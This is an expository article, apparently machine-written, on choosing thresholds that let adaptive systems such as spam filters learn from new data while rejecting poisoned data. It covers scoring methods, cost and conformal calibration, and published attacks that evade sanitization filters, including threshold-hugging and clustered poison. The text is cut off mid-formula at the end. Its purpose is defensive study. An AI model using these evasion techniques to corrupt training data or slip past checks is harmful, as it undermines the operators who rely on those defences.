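# Setting the threshold between learning from new data and rejecting corrupted data in adaptive AI systems

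## Why a system that keeps learning must sometimes refuse data

Engineers train many machine-learning models on a fixed set of examples and leave their parameters unchanged after deployment. An adaptive system keeps changing its parameters, stored data or memory after deployment, using the data it receives. Spam filters and malware detectors do this because mail and software keep changing. Tools that predict stock prices also do it. Some language-model agents write notes to a memory that they consult later, and a false note can mislead them for as long as it stays there.

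An adaptive system learns from outside data, some of which are corrupted, by accident or by attack, and misrepresent what it should learn. The system must refuse corrupted data to avoid learning from them, but if it refuses everything unfamiliar, it will miss the changes it is meant to follow. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues observe in *The security of machine learning* (2010) that the adaptability that makes learning useful in computer security is also a vulnerability.

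Designers therefore make the system test new data before learning from them. The system gives each new item an acceptance score, which is higher the more suspect the item looks. If the score exceeds a set acceptance threshold, the system refuses the item, limits its influence or holds it back. Where the threshold is set affects both how quickly the system can follow a real change and how far an attacker can manipulate it.

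### One message through a spam filter

Gmail is a familiar adaptive system. Its spam filters learn from what users do, which helps them keep up with changing spam tactics (Kumaran, 2022, *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*). *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes part of the mechanism. Gmail combines users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" with automatic classifications to keep running statistics on each source of mail, which it uses to calculate the sender's reputation.

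In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues consider an organisation that runs SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, for all its staff and retrains it periodically, for instance every week, on everyone's mail. Suppose the organisation is a building firm and an employee reports a message containing the word "tender" as spam.

The data includes both the message's text and its label, "spam", and either can be wrong.

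An acceptance score is used to decide whether the filter should learn from a message. It might measure how little the message resembles earlier mail with the same label. SpamBayes sorts mail using a separate spam score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as unsure up to 0.9 and as spam above that.

The system then compares the acceptance score with the threshold. SpamAssassin, another filter, uses a similar check when it learns from mail without a user's help. By default, it learns a message as non-spam if the message scores below 0.1, and as spam if it scores above 12.0 with at least 3 points from the header and 3 from the body. It does not learn from messages that score between the two limits. These doubtful messages are in the middle of the scale, so a high acceptance score would correspond to a middling spam score.

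If the reported message passes, the filter updates its word counts. In SpamBayes, a word's raw score is the fraction of spam messages that contain it, divided by the sum of that fraction and the corresponding fraction for legitimate mail. Suppose the firm's archive holds 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and "tender" occurs in 2 of the spam and 8 of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is 0.20. Adding one spam message that contains the word raises the score to 0.27, and adding ten instead raises it to 0.60. SpamBayes then pulls each raw score towards a prior value, most strongly for words it has seen in few messages, and combines the scores of the most significant words into a score for the whole message.

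In the last step, next week's genuine invitation to tender starts with a worse score and may land in the spam folder. Many users hardly ever look there, as Taylor and colleagues point out, so the "Not Spam" click that would correct the filter may never come. An accepted item can therefore change both the filter and the feedback the filter later receives.

### The update in general form

SpamBayes in this example retrains in batches. In online learning the items arrive one after another and the learner updates its model after each. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, use the most basic widespread method, online gradient descent:

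$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, x_t, y_t)$$

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the model's parameters when item t arrives, x<sub>t</sub> is the item and y<sub>t</sub> is its label. The loss ℓ measures how badly the current model predicts that label. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the update subtracts it. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Wang and colleagues keep it fixed, while *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) uses a rate that typically shrinks over time. When an acceptance test rejects an item, the system leaves the parameters unchanged.

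A model with one parameter shows what the learning rate, η, does. The model estimates the usual number of links in a legitimate message, and its loss is half the squared difference between the estimate and the number in a new message. Each update moves the estimate by the fraction η of that difference. With an estimate of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a message with 12 links moves the estimate to 3. If legitimate mail has changed and now carries 12 links, seven such messages close just over half of the original gap. Seven 12-link messages from an attacker would move the estimate exactly as far, because the formula does not depend on whether a message is legitimate.

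By the same arithmetic, after one false message pushes the estimate from 2 to 3, it takes seven ordinary messages to remove half of the error. A smaller learning rate would have made the initial error smaller, but it would also have slowed both the recovery and the learning of a real change, since the rate applies to every item alike. Wang and Chaudhuri note that changing one item in the stream influences every later version of the model, and that the order of the items matters. Neither is a concern when trainers look for the model that best fits a fixed collection of data.

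### Two errors, one threshold

An acceptance test can reject genuine data, which is a false rejection, or let the system learn from corrupted data, which is a false acceptance. These errors are different from a spam filter's mistakes in sorting mail. The filter may deliver a spam message to the inbox and still correctly learn from a user's later report of it.

Suppose that in one week the building firm's filter receives 1,000 genuine reports and 50 corrupted ones, that acceptance scores run from 0 to 1, and that the two groups overlap. Three possible thresholds might then give these invented counts:

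| Acceptance threshold | Genuine reports refused | Corrupted reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (strict) | 240 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 14 |
| 0.7 (loose) | 20 | 35 |

Whatever the numbers, raising the threshold can only add items to the accepted set, since every item that passes at 0.3 also passes at 0.5. Raising it can therefore never reduce false acceptances, and lowering it can never reduce false rejections. If only one kind of item has scores in part of the scale, moving the threshold through that part can reduce one error without increasing the other. After that, any further reduction in one error increases the other. Reducing both errors together requires a score that better separates genuine from corrupted items, and an attacker who understands the score will try to make corrupted items look ordinary.

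The best row of the table depends on how much harm corrupted reports do, as well as on the number of errors. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 recovers 150 genuine reports and admits 11 more corrupted ones. That is worthwhile if each corrupted report does little harm, but not if those 11 are enough to make the filter block a customer.

If the score measures distance from past data, the test refuses the genuine items that least resemble the past, which are often the ones the system could learn most from. Wang and colleagues note that a learner that discards inputs beyond a certain size cannot make that limit arbitrarily small, because it would then reject clean points as well and learn more slowly. A strict threshold reduces plasticity, which is how fast and how fully a system learns a genuine change.

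### Four explanations for the same counts

If the word "tender" appears in more and more messages labelled as spam over a month, the increase could have at least four causes.

An error in the data could be random noise. People click the wrong button, or two colleagues receive the same circular and only one reports it. These errors go in both directions, so with enough data they largely cancel out.

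Honest mistakes in spam reporting are systematic. Some employees may report a trade bulletin they once signed up for, because reporting is quicker than cancelling the subscription. Google's help page *Report spam in Gmail* recommends the unsubscribe link for such mail. Missing reports can also bias a filter. Taylor and colleagues describe a new spam campaign that fewer than half of the recipients report. Unless the engineers choose training examples carefully, most copies of the new spam may enter the training set as legitimate mail. More data of the same kind will not fix this, because the errors are all in the same direction.

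Concept drift is a genuine change over time in the process that produces the data. For example, spammers may have discovered that builders open messages about tenders. Taylor and colleagues call abuse a highly non-stationary process, meaning that its statistical pattern keeps changing. Some of the change is slow, as when spammers moved to reputable free mail services to get past sender authentication. During a phishing campaign against one bank's customers, however, the source and content of the messages can change by the hour. The filter has to adapt quickly from relatively few samples, which gives attackers an opening because they can supply a few samples too.

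The remaining possibility is poisoning, in which an attacker supplies corrupted data to make the system learn something they want. A rival builder might be sending spam full of the word "tender". Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to shift Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

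The same counter in SpamBayes goes up in all four cases, but the appropriate response differs: average over noise, correct the labels after honest error, learn drift quickly, and keep poison out. An attacker can cause drift as well as poisoning. A spammer who rewords a message to slip past the filter has changed what spam looks like, and the filter ought to learn the new wording. Barreno and colleagues note that real sources of data often drift without any attacker, and that attackers can also easily cause a shift. Data are poisonous when they misrepresent what the filter should learn, and it can be very hard to tell such data from a genuine change.

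### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

Some attackers poison training data to damage a system's overall performance. Nelson and colleagues describe an attacker who fills spam with words common in legitimate mail. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it blocks so much legitimate mail that users turn it off or have to search the spam folder constantly, and they see more spam either way. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "availability breakdown" for attacks that disrupt a system's service to its users.

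The attacker's other aim is to cause one chosen mistake. A dishonest contractor could send the victim spam containing the names of competing firms, their products and their employees, so that the filter later hides the competitors' bids. The filter still handles other mail normally, which makes the attack harder to notice than general damage. An attacker can also train a filter to let spam through. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, the spam reads "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and the attacker first sends a harmless message using nearly the same words in another order. A filter that looks only at single words, and learns that message as legitimate, will be more likely to let the spam through. In a backdoor attack, which NIST treats separately from targeted poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to any item they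 want the model to misclassify.

Attackers differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. An attacker trying to corrupt a spam filter may know the exact text of a message the victim will receive, or only the language the victim writes in. Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker's knowledge, as is common in security research. Wang and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows the acceptance rule, including its threshold. This is a severe assumption, but Wang and Chaudhuri point out that attackers can often work out a system's parameters from outside, and a defence that depends on a secret threshold fails once an attacker learns the threshold.

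How much data an attacker controls is separate from how much the attacker knows. The attacker's share, written ν (the Greek letter nu), is the fraction of incoming data the attacker controls. In the table's example, ν would be 50 out of 1,050, or just under 5%, if all the corrupted reports came from one attacker. An attacker who controlled the whole stream could teach the system almost anything, so most analysis concerns smaller shares.

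The share doesn't measure what the attacker can do with each item. Nelson and colleagues let the attacker write any message body but not the headers, and assume the filter always trains on attack messages as spam. Such messages are easy to get into the training set. If the organisation retrains on all its mail, they enter automatically. If staff label the mail by hand, the messages enter correctly labelled as spam. Even if the filter retrains only on its own mistakes, the attacker may be able to write messages that it misclassifies.

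Wang and colleagues compare two kinds of attacker. A semi-online attacker sees the entire data stream in advance, can insert up to a fixed number of items anywhere in it, and cares only about the final model. A fully-online attacker sees only the data that has arrived so far, can insert items only at set positions, and tries to make the model perform badly throughout. The fully-online case is closer to an adaptive system in daily use, because such a system has no final model.

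Resistance is how little an attacker with given means can change the system. Any claim about resistance has to include those means, because a filter may withstand an attacker who sends one message in a thousand and cannot choose its label, but fail against one who controls 5% of the reports and chooses every label.

### An older dilemma about forgetting

The conflict between plasticity and resistance resembles the stability-plasticity dilemma, an older problem in research on brains and neural networks. The problem is how a brain or a network can learn quickly without losing what it has already learned. *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition* traces the term in neural-network research to the 1970s, and Grossberg (1984) used it to head a discussion of adult perception in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive and Motivational Theory*.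 According to Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, a system with too much plasticity constantly forgets earlier data, while one with too much stability cannot encode new data efficiently.

Catastrophic forgetting, the sudden collapse of old memories during new learning, is the extreme case of too much plasticity. *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* notes that the stability-plasticity dilemma, which concerns the balance between fast learning and stable memory, is an older idea than catastrophic forgetting.

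A network can lose an old task while learning a new one from accurate data, so rejecting every corrupted item would not prevent this kind of forgetting. Preventing forgetting does not keep out false data either. A list of blocked email senders that never drops an entry will still store an honest supplier's address if someone reports it as a spammer. Stability can even prolong the harm, because a system that retains what it has learned will also retain what it learned from corrupted data.

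## Scoring new data and setting a fixed threshold

A threshold cannot separate two items that have the same acceptance score, so the choice of score limits how well any threshold can work. Most published scores measure how far an item lies from data the system already has, but they use different measures of distance.

### What the common scores measure

To score a message, the system first turns it into a list of numbers, x, such as the number of links and the number of pictures. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

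The simplest score is the norm of x, which is its distance from the origin:

$$s_{\text{norm}}(x) = \lVert x\rVert = \sqrt{x_1^2+\cdots+x_d^2}$$

A norm filter rejects very large inputs, which could otherwise change a model a lot in one step. It needs no past data. It doesn't use the label, so it can't detect an ordinary message with the wrong label.

The centroid score does use the label. It measures the distance from x to the class centroid μ<sub>y</sub>, the average of earlier items with the same label:

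$$s_{\text{centroid}}(x,y) = \lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$$

Every feature counts equally in this distance, including features that have nothing to do with whether a message is spam. The Slab score counts only distance along the line that joins the two centroids:

$$s_{\text{Slab}}(x,y) = \left|(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)\right|$$

For each label, the accepted items then fill the space between two parallel planes.

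A system can also use the loss that it computes for learning anyway. In logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, the loss is

$$\ell(\theta,x,y)=\log\left(1+e^{-y\,\theta^\top x}\right)$$

It is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the label and large when the model confidently predicts the other one.

An invented example shows how much the scores can disagree. Suppose the average spam message has 6 links and 2 pictures, and the average legitimate message has 1 link and 2 pictures. The current model looks only at links and draws the line at 3.5. Users report three messages as spam:

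| Message reported as spam | Norm | Centroid distance | Slab score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 links, 3 pictures | 7.6 | 1.4 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 6 links, 12 pictures | 13.4 | 10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 link, 2 pictures | 2.2 | 5 | 25 | 2.58 |

The norm and the centroid distance are highest for the second message, which is spam with unusually many pictures. The Slab score and the loss are highest for the third, which looks exactly like average legitimate mail. If the main worry is false reports, the Slab score and the loss are more useful. But if spammers have just started sending messages with a single link, the third report is correct, and using either of these scores makes it the most likely to be rejected.

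*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) examines two further scores. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an item to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the data. The SVD (singular value decomposition) score measures how much of an item lies outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data.

Another approach is to measure the harm an item does when the system learns from it. Nelson and colleagues call theirs Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new message q, the defender draws a training set T of 20 messages and a validation set V of 50 from the initial pool of mail. The defender trains SpamBayes on T with and without q, compares the errors on V, and averages over five such draws:

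$$s_{\text{RONI}}(q)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\text{errors on }V_i\text{ with }q\;-\;\text{errors on }V_i\text{ without }q\Big]$$

The initial pool acts as a trusted reference, meaning data or an earlier model that the designers assume the attacker has not touched.

Nelson's group tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and 105 messages from dictionary attacks, which stuff spam with tens of thousands of common words. One such attack, using 90,000 words from Usenet newsgroups, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when it supplied 1% of a 10,000-message training set. In the RONI test, every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between these values rejected all the attack messages and none of the ordinary spam.

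The paper describes this experiment as preliminary. A single message has far more influence in a training set of 20 messages than in one of 10,000, so the gap may be narrower at realistic sizes. RONI also failed to tell focused attacks, such as the dishonest contractor's, from ordinary spam, because a validation set drawn from old mail may contain nothing like the target message. Yet with 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the target's words correctly changed the classification of 60% of target messages. Old validation mail is also a problem for an adaptive system, because a message that teaches the filter about a new kind of spam can't improve its results on mail from before the change.

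### Weighing the two errors

Once the system has a score, the designer can set the threshold by comparing the harm from the two possible errors. Let p be the share of data that is corrupted, C<sub>r</sub> the harm from rejecting a genuine item, and C<sub>a</sub> the harm from accepting a corrupted one. Let g(s) and c(s) describe how common the score s is among genuine and corrupted items, respectively.

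Among items that score about s, the genuine ones occur in proportion to (1 − p)g(s) and the corrupted ones in proportion to p·c(s). Refusing them all costs (1 − p)g(s)C<sub>r</sub>, and accepting them all costs p·c(s)C<sub>a</sub>. Accepting is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first, which rearranges to

$$\frac{c(s)}{g(s)}<\frac{(1-p)\,C_r}{p\,C_a}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a corrupted item and a genuine item are to receive that score. The right side depends only on how harmful each kind of error is and how common corruption is.

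Suppose genuine scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and corrupted scores follow one with mean 3 and the same spread. The likelihood ratio is then e<sup>3s − 4.5</sup>. Taking logarithms gives a single threshold:

$$\tau = 1.5+\frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{(1-p)\,C_r}{p\,C_a}$$

If a false acceptance does 50 times as much harm as a false rejection, the threshold depends on p as follows. The last two columns give the total harm for 10,000 items, counting each false rejection as 1.

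| Corrupted share p | Threshold | Genuine refused | Corrupted accepted | Total cost | Cost with the other row's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.73 | 4% | 10% | 920 | 1,840 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 18% | 2% | 2,550 | 5,460 |

When corruption is ten times as common, it becomes worth rejecting more than four times as large a share of the genuine data. Misjudging p tenfold in either direction roughly doubles the loss. The threshold depends on the logarithm of C<sub>a</sub>, so doubling C<sub>a</sub> lowers it by only 0.23, and a rough estimate of the harm may be good enough.

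The rule treats every false acceptance as a separate loss of the same size, which is reasonable for misclicks but doubtful for poisoning, where later items can build on the effect of earlier ones.

### When the attacker knows the threshold

The normal distribution with mean 3 describes corrupted items produced without regard to the threshold. An attacker who knows that the threshold is 1.73 can make every corrupted item score 1.72. In the 1% case, all 100 corrupted items then pass instead of 10, and the total cost rises from 920 to about 5,400.

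If the designer lowers the threshold, the attacker can craft corrupted items that score below it. The threshold then limits how extreme each corrupted item can be, but not how many get in. This still helps if milder items do less harm.

Suppose harm is proportional to the score, so that an item scoring 3 does 50 units of harm, an item scoring 1.5 does 25, and an item scoring 0 or less does none. With 1% corruption and a threshold of 1.73, the attacker's items do about 29 units of harm each, and the total harm is about 3,300. The threshold that minimizes total harm against this attacker is about 1.31. At that threshold, the system refuses 9% of genuine data and the total harm is about 3,100, which is slightly lower but still more than three times the 920 that the cost rule predicted. With 10% corruption, the best threshold falls to 0, where the system refuses half of all genuine data.

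These figures depend on the assumed link between score and harm, but they suggest that moving the threshold can't make up for a score the attacker can control. Attackers do not always have that much control. To lower the RONI score of a dictionary message, for example, an attacker has to make the message less harmful, perhaps by including fewer words. Nelson and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that an attacker could adjust the messages to get past checks on email size or word distribution, but they do not study that arms race.

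### Calibrating on trusted scores

The cost rule requires the distribution of scores for corrupted data, which designers rarely know and attackers can change. Scores for genuine data are easier to obtain. A team might confirm by hand that 999 messages are genuine, score them, and set the threshold at the 95% quantile, the value that 95% of those scores do not exceed. If future genuine messages come from the same process, the system will reject about 5% of them.

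Conformal p-values make this precise for a finite number of trusted scores. For a new item with score s and trusted scores s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub>, the p-value (written q to keep it apart from the corrupted share p) is

$$q(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

The system rejects the item when q is at or below a chosen level α. With 999 trusted scores and α at 5%, it rejects an item when 49 or fewer trusted scores equal or exceed the new one.

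If the new item is genuine, the probability that q is at or below α is at most α. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower limit of ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1) when scores vary continuously, so the probability is close to α. The result assumes only exchangeability, meaning that reordering the items would not change their joint probability. A genuine new item is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score.

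For the same reason, the guarantee covers only false rejections. With α at 5%, random scores would satisfy it and still let through 95% of corrupted items. The system also needs enough trusted scores. With only 18, q can never fall below 1/19, or 5.3%, so the system would reject nothing.

The 5% false-rejection rate is also an average over all the trusted sets the team might have collected. Any one set gives a threshold somewhat too high or too low. With 99 trusted scores, the true false-rejection rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 5%, and with 999 scores, about 0.7. Since the system compares every new item with the same trusted set, the p-values depend on one another, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. An unrepresentative set therefore affects all later decisions. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers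 a stronger guarantee that applies to the particular set collected. For any outlier detector, it gives an upper confidence bound on the false-rejection rate at every possible threshold on the raw scores. Using this method sometimes lowers the chance of catching real outliers.

Most refusals can be mistakes even when the false rejection rate is low. If 1% of 10,000 items are corrupted and α is 5%, the system refuses about 495 genuine items and at most 100 corrupted ones, so more than four-fifths of its refusals are wrong. To limit this proportion, designers can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of genuine items among those refused. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses conformal p-values to do this when a batch of items arrives together.

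Concept drift breaks exchangeability. In the normal example, the threshold for α = 5% is 1.645. If genuine scores shift upwards by one standard deviation because the world has changed, the system will reject 26% of genuine items for as long as the threshold stays fixed.

Calibration fails in another way if the attacker has contaminated the data that the scores come from. Nelson's group used a similar method to set SpamBayes's two cut-offs for sorting mail. They trained the filter on half of the training mail and chose new cut-offs from its scores on the other half, with dictionary-attack messages mixed into the mail. The filter no longer classified any legitimate message as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the mail.

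### Thresholds that stop an attack and thresholds that slow it

Wang and colleagues worked out when a fixed threshold can stop an attacker who knows its value, for logistic regression trained with online gradient descent. The attacker has a target model, θ*, and can insert a limited number of items, all of which must pass the filter. The defender computes the class centroids from clean initial data.

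The researchers tested each filter with a deliberately simple attack, in which every poison item points from the current model towards the target. They call the situation easy if this attack gets close to the target with few items, and hard if no attack can reach the target, however many items it uses. In the intermediate regime, attacks may be fast, slow or impossible.

A norm filter is always in the easy regime. It accepts any sufficiently small item, whatever its direction, so the attacker can send x = γ(θ* − θ<sub>t</sub>) with the label +1 and a small enough γ. The learner's update then gives

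$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^* = \left(1-\frac{\eta\gamma}{1+e^{\theta_t^\top x}}\right)(\theta_t-\theta^*)$$

The factor in brackets stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount, so each item removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 5%, 90 items reduce the model's distance from the target to less than 1% of its original value, and 180 reduce it to less than 0.01%. Lowering the norm limit R increases the number of items the attacker needs, roughly in proportion to 1/R when R is small, but never makes the attack impossible.

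Centroid and Slab filters can do better, depending on whether they accept the origin, the item whose features are all zero. In the experiments, the researchers subtracted the mean from each data set, so the origin is the average item. If the origin falls well within a filter's threshold under either label, the filter also accepts small items in every direction from it, and the attack on the norm filter works on this filter too.

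The centroid score of the origin is the length of the centroid, ‖μ<sub>y</sub>‖. The centroid filter is therefore in the easy regime when the threshold exceeds the length of the shorter centroid. The Slab filter is in the easy regime when the threshold exceeds the smaller of the two values of |(μ<sub>+</sub> − μ<sub>−</sub>)<sup>⊤</sup>μ<sub>y</sub>|.

The hard regime requires a low threshold, and the change the attacker wants must also oppose what the model learns from genuine data. For the centroid filter, the threshold must be no larger than each centroid's component along the attacker's direction.

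Suppose the centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and an attacker wants to lower both of the model's parameters equally. Each centroid's projection onto that diagonal has length 1.41. The centroid filter is in the hard regime up to a threshold of 1.41, in the intermediate regime up to 2, and in the easy regime above 2. The Slab filter is in the hard regime whenever it accepts only items less than 2 from their centroid along the line between the centroids, because every accepted item then pushes the first parameter up, and the attacker needs it to go down. The second feature can take any value within the norm limit, so the filter can block this attack while being lenient about features that do not separate the classes. That leniency also means it does little to stop an attacker who wants to change only the second parameter.

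In the intermediate regime, the number of items an attacker needs can vary erratically with their size. In one of the paper's examples, the model has a single parameter at 0.5, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 1. An attacker who can choose any size up to 10 needs only one item, of size about 1.63. An attacker restricted to items of size 10 needs at least 8, and one restricted to size 20 needs at least 551, because the model learns almost nothing from a very large item whose label it already predicts with confidence. With items of size 2.5 only, the first item moves the parameter past the target to 1.058, and the attacker can never bring it back.

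Wang's group then ran experiments on four data sets: breast-cancer records, IMDB film reviews, handwritten digits (1 versus 7), and pictures of bags and sandals. The attacker added 80 to 200 items at the end of the stream, trying to turn the model into the exact opposite of the one learned from clean data. The group set thresholds at every tenth percentile of the clean data's scores, so they knew how much clean data each threshold would reject.

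The norm filter was the weakest. The Slab filter had the widest hard regime and stayed in it even with a threshold loose enough to keep 70% to 80% of clean examples. Full protection against this attack therefore meant discarding 20% to 30% of the genuine data. The boundaries between regimes did not always match the theory. At strict thresholds in the predicted easy regime, the attacker sometimes ran out of items before reaching the target, but succeeded with a larger learning rate.

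In a second set of experiments, the attacker controlled 10% of the stream and tried to cause errors throughout. The researchers set thresholds that kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of clean examples. The error rate was usually lowest at 70% or 90%. Stricter thresholds slowed learning too much, and looser ones let the poisoned data take effect too quickly. The Slab filter did best on all four data sets, and its error rate stayed low when the attacker's share rose to 20%.

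The best threshold also depends on how hard the task is. The breast cancer data set, with 9 features, was the hardest to poison because clean examples quickly undid the damage. On the film reviews, when the filter was weak, the attacker could cause more errors than there were poison items. The paper proves an extreme version of this contrast for a norm filter and an attacker who adds one item for every ten clean ones. If the input is a single number whose sign gives the label, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples. If there are 10,000 features and each clean example informs the model about only one of them, the attacker can, with more than 99% probability, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. This is because one poison item can lower 1,000 parameters at once, while a clean example raises only one.

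### How attackers beat five filters at once

The Slab filter's strong results come from fairly small feature spaces and centroids the attacker could not alter. Koh and colleagues studied a harder case for the defender, who computes the scores from a fixed dataset that already contains poison, discards the most suspect 5% of each class and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker adds poison equal to 3% of the clean data and knows the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, but doesn't know which of five filters the defender will use: centroid, Slab, loss, SVD or nearest-neighbour.

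The attack, which combined two methods, raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data set and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, whichever filter was in place.

One was to concentrate the poison in a few places. An item far from all genuine data still has close neighbours if the attacker puts several others beside it, so its nearest-neighbour score stays low. A tight cluster also has more influence on which directions the SVD score treats as normal, and the model is more likely to fit it, which lowers the loss on those points. Koh's group proved that, against two common kinds of linear classifier with a fixed filter of suitable shape, two distinct poison points (one per class) can achieve anything that a larger variety of points could. Discarding exact duplicates would not help much, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

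Clusters do not get past the centroid and Slab filters, since 3% of the data can hardly move an average. For these filters, the attackers used constrained optimisation to search for the most damaging points that would still pass. In one version, they first chose a bad model that fit the clean training data fairly well, and then looked for poison that would lead the learner to it. They also required the poison to have low loss under the bad model, so that it would pass the loss filter once the learner had trained on it. This version reached 17% error on Enron after 27 seconds of computing, while a more direct search took 286 minutes.

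Of the five filters, only the centroid filter was essential, because without a limit on distance the attacker could change the model arbitrarily. The Slab filter lowered the error the attacker could cause by a few percentage points, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters contributed almost nothing. The attack had no appreciable effect on handwritten digits, where the classes are easy to separate and the data set has 13,007 examples for 784 features, compared with 4,137 examples for 5,116 features in Enron.

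This helps explain why the Slab filter looks much better in the work of Wang and colleagues. They reduced the IMDB reviews to 100 features, while Koh's group used 89,527. The Slab filter checks only one direction, so each extra feature gives an attacker another direction that the filter does not cover. The two papers also define success differently. A filter in the hard regime prevents the attacker from reaching one chosen model but may still allow other harmful changes. Wang's group tried a version of the concentrated attack on their online learner and found it ineffective because it does not account for the order in which items arrive.

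Koh's group also tested older attacks that were not designed to evade filters, and the filters stopped all of them. A filter's success against such attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who has prepared for it.

### Whether newer filters do better

Several 2026 papers report good results from filters against backdoor attacks, which rely on a planted pattern. *TraceGuard* (2026) chooses how much data to remove even when the amount of poison is unknown, which addresses a weakness of rules that always discard a fixed percentage, such as 5%. When 20% of a data set was poison from the BadCLIP++ attack, it removed 20.07% of the data, including all the poison. The attack's success rate fell from 99.20% to 4.00%.

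The method did less well on another attack, TokenSwap. With 25% poison, it again caught all the poison but removed half the data set, including a third of the clean examples. With 50% poison, it removed the right amount of data and caught 92.13% of the poison. The authors acknowledge that the method can also miss small poison sets, which may be more likely in a system with many contributors.

High removal rates can also be misleading. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter for systems that recognise spoken commands. In most tests it removed over 98% of the poison, and it never removed more than 8% of the genuine data. But a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to make the attack's success rate jump, and in one set of trials a filter that removed 99% of the poison still left 54. The last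 few poisoned examples a filter accepts can do far more harm than an average per item would suggest.

For regression, where the model predicts a number, the recent evidence is less encouraging. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack that trades some damage for a lower chance of detection. They built it against an unprotected model, with no knowledge of the defence, and it still got past the leading filters. In some cases the filtered model performed worse than one with no filter. Many industrial sensors come from the same few suppliers and share flaws, so the researchers argue that an attacker can often corrupt many of them with little extra effort. Spreading small changes over many data points may then work better than making large changes to a few.

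Most of the filters tested alongside BayesClean need to know what fraction of the data is poisoned. Defenders do not know this in practice, and a wrong estimate can harm the model even when the data are clean. BayesClean does not need this figure. It uses a model that estimates its own uncertainty, and judges each point by where it falls within the model's range of plausible values. It improves on earlier filters when the attack is stealthy and the number of poisoned points is large.

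*SAGE* (2026) reviews filters that work without any trusted data and finds that they tend to discard a lot of clean data to catch the poisoned data. It cites a test of five filtering criteria on a standard image dataset. None of them picked out clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. *SAGE* starts from a small set of verified examples, both clean and poisoned. Investigations of past incidents produce both kinds, but existing defences use only the clean ones. A designer could also use both kinds to estimate the two score distributions in the cost rule, although the estimate for corrupted data holds only while new attacks resemble the old ones.

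## How far accepted data can move a model

If an attacker keeps every item just below the acceptance threshold, the system accepts them all. Protection then depends on how far those items can move the model in small steps. This distance is very hard to calculate for most models, but researchers have calculated it for a detector that learns only an average. For that detector, it depends on the threshold, the length of the detector's memory and the attacker's share of the data.

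### A detector that learns an average

An online centroid detector looks for unusual data, such as a request to a web server that may be an attempt to break in. It keeps the mean, c, of the data it has learned from and scores each new item x by the centroid distance, ‖x − c‖. If this distance is within the threshold, a fixed radius r, the detector treats the item as normal and learns from it, which shifts the mean slightly. Otherwise it raises an alarm and learns nothing. The region it treats as normal is therefore a ball that moves with the accepted data, whereas Wang and colleagues computed their centroids once, from clean data.

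Engineers have used such detectors on network traffic, wireless sensors and jet engine vibration. In 2006, Nelson and Joseph analysed how an attacker could mislead a detector that keeps all its data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, extended the analysis to detectors that forget old data and to attackers who control only part of the data stream.

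The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular item, the target, which initially lies outside the ball. The attacker can send new items but cannot change stored ones. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker always knows where the mean is. This is fairly realistic in network security, because anyone who can watch the protected server's traffic sees roughly the same data as the detector.

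They measure the attacker's progress as displacement:

$$D_i=\frac{(c_i-c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

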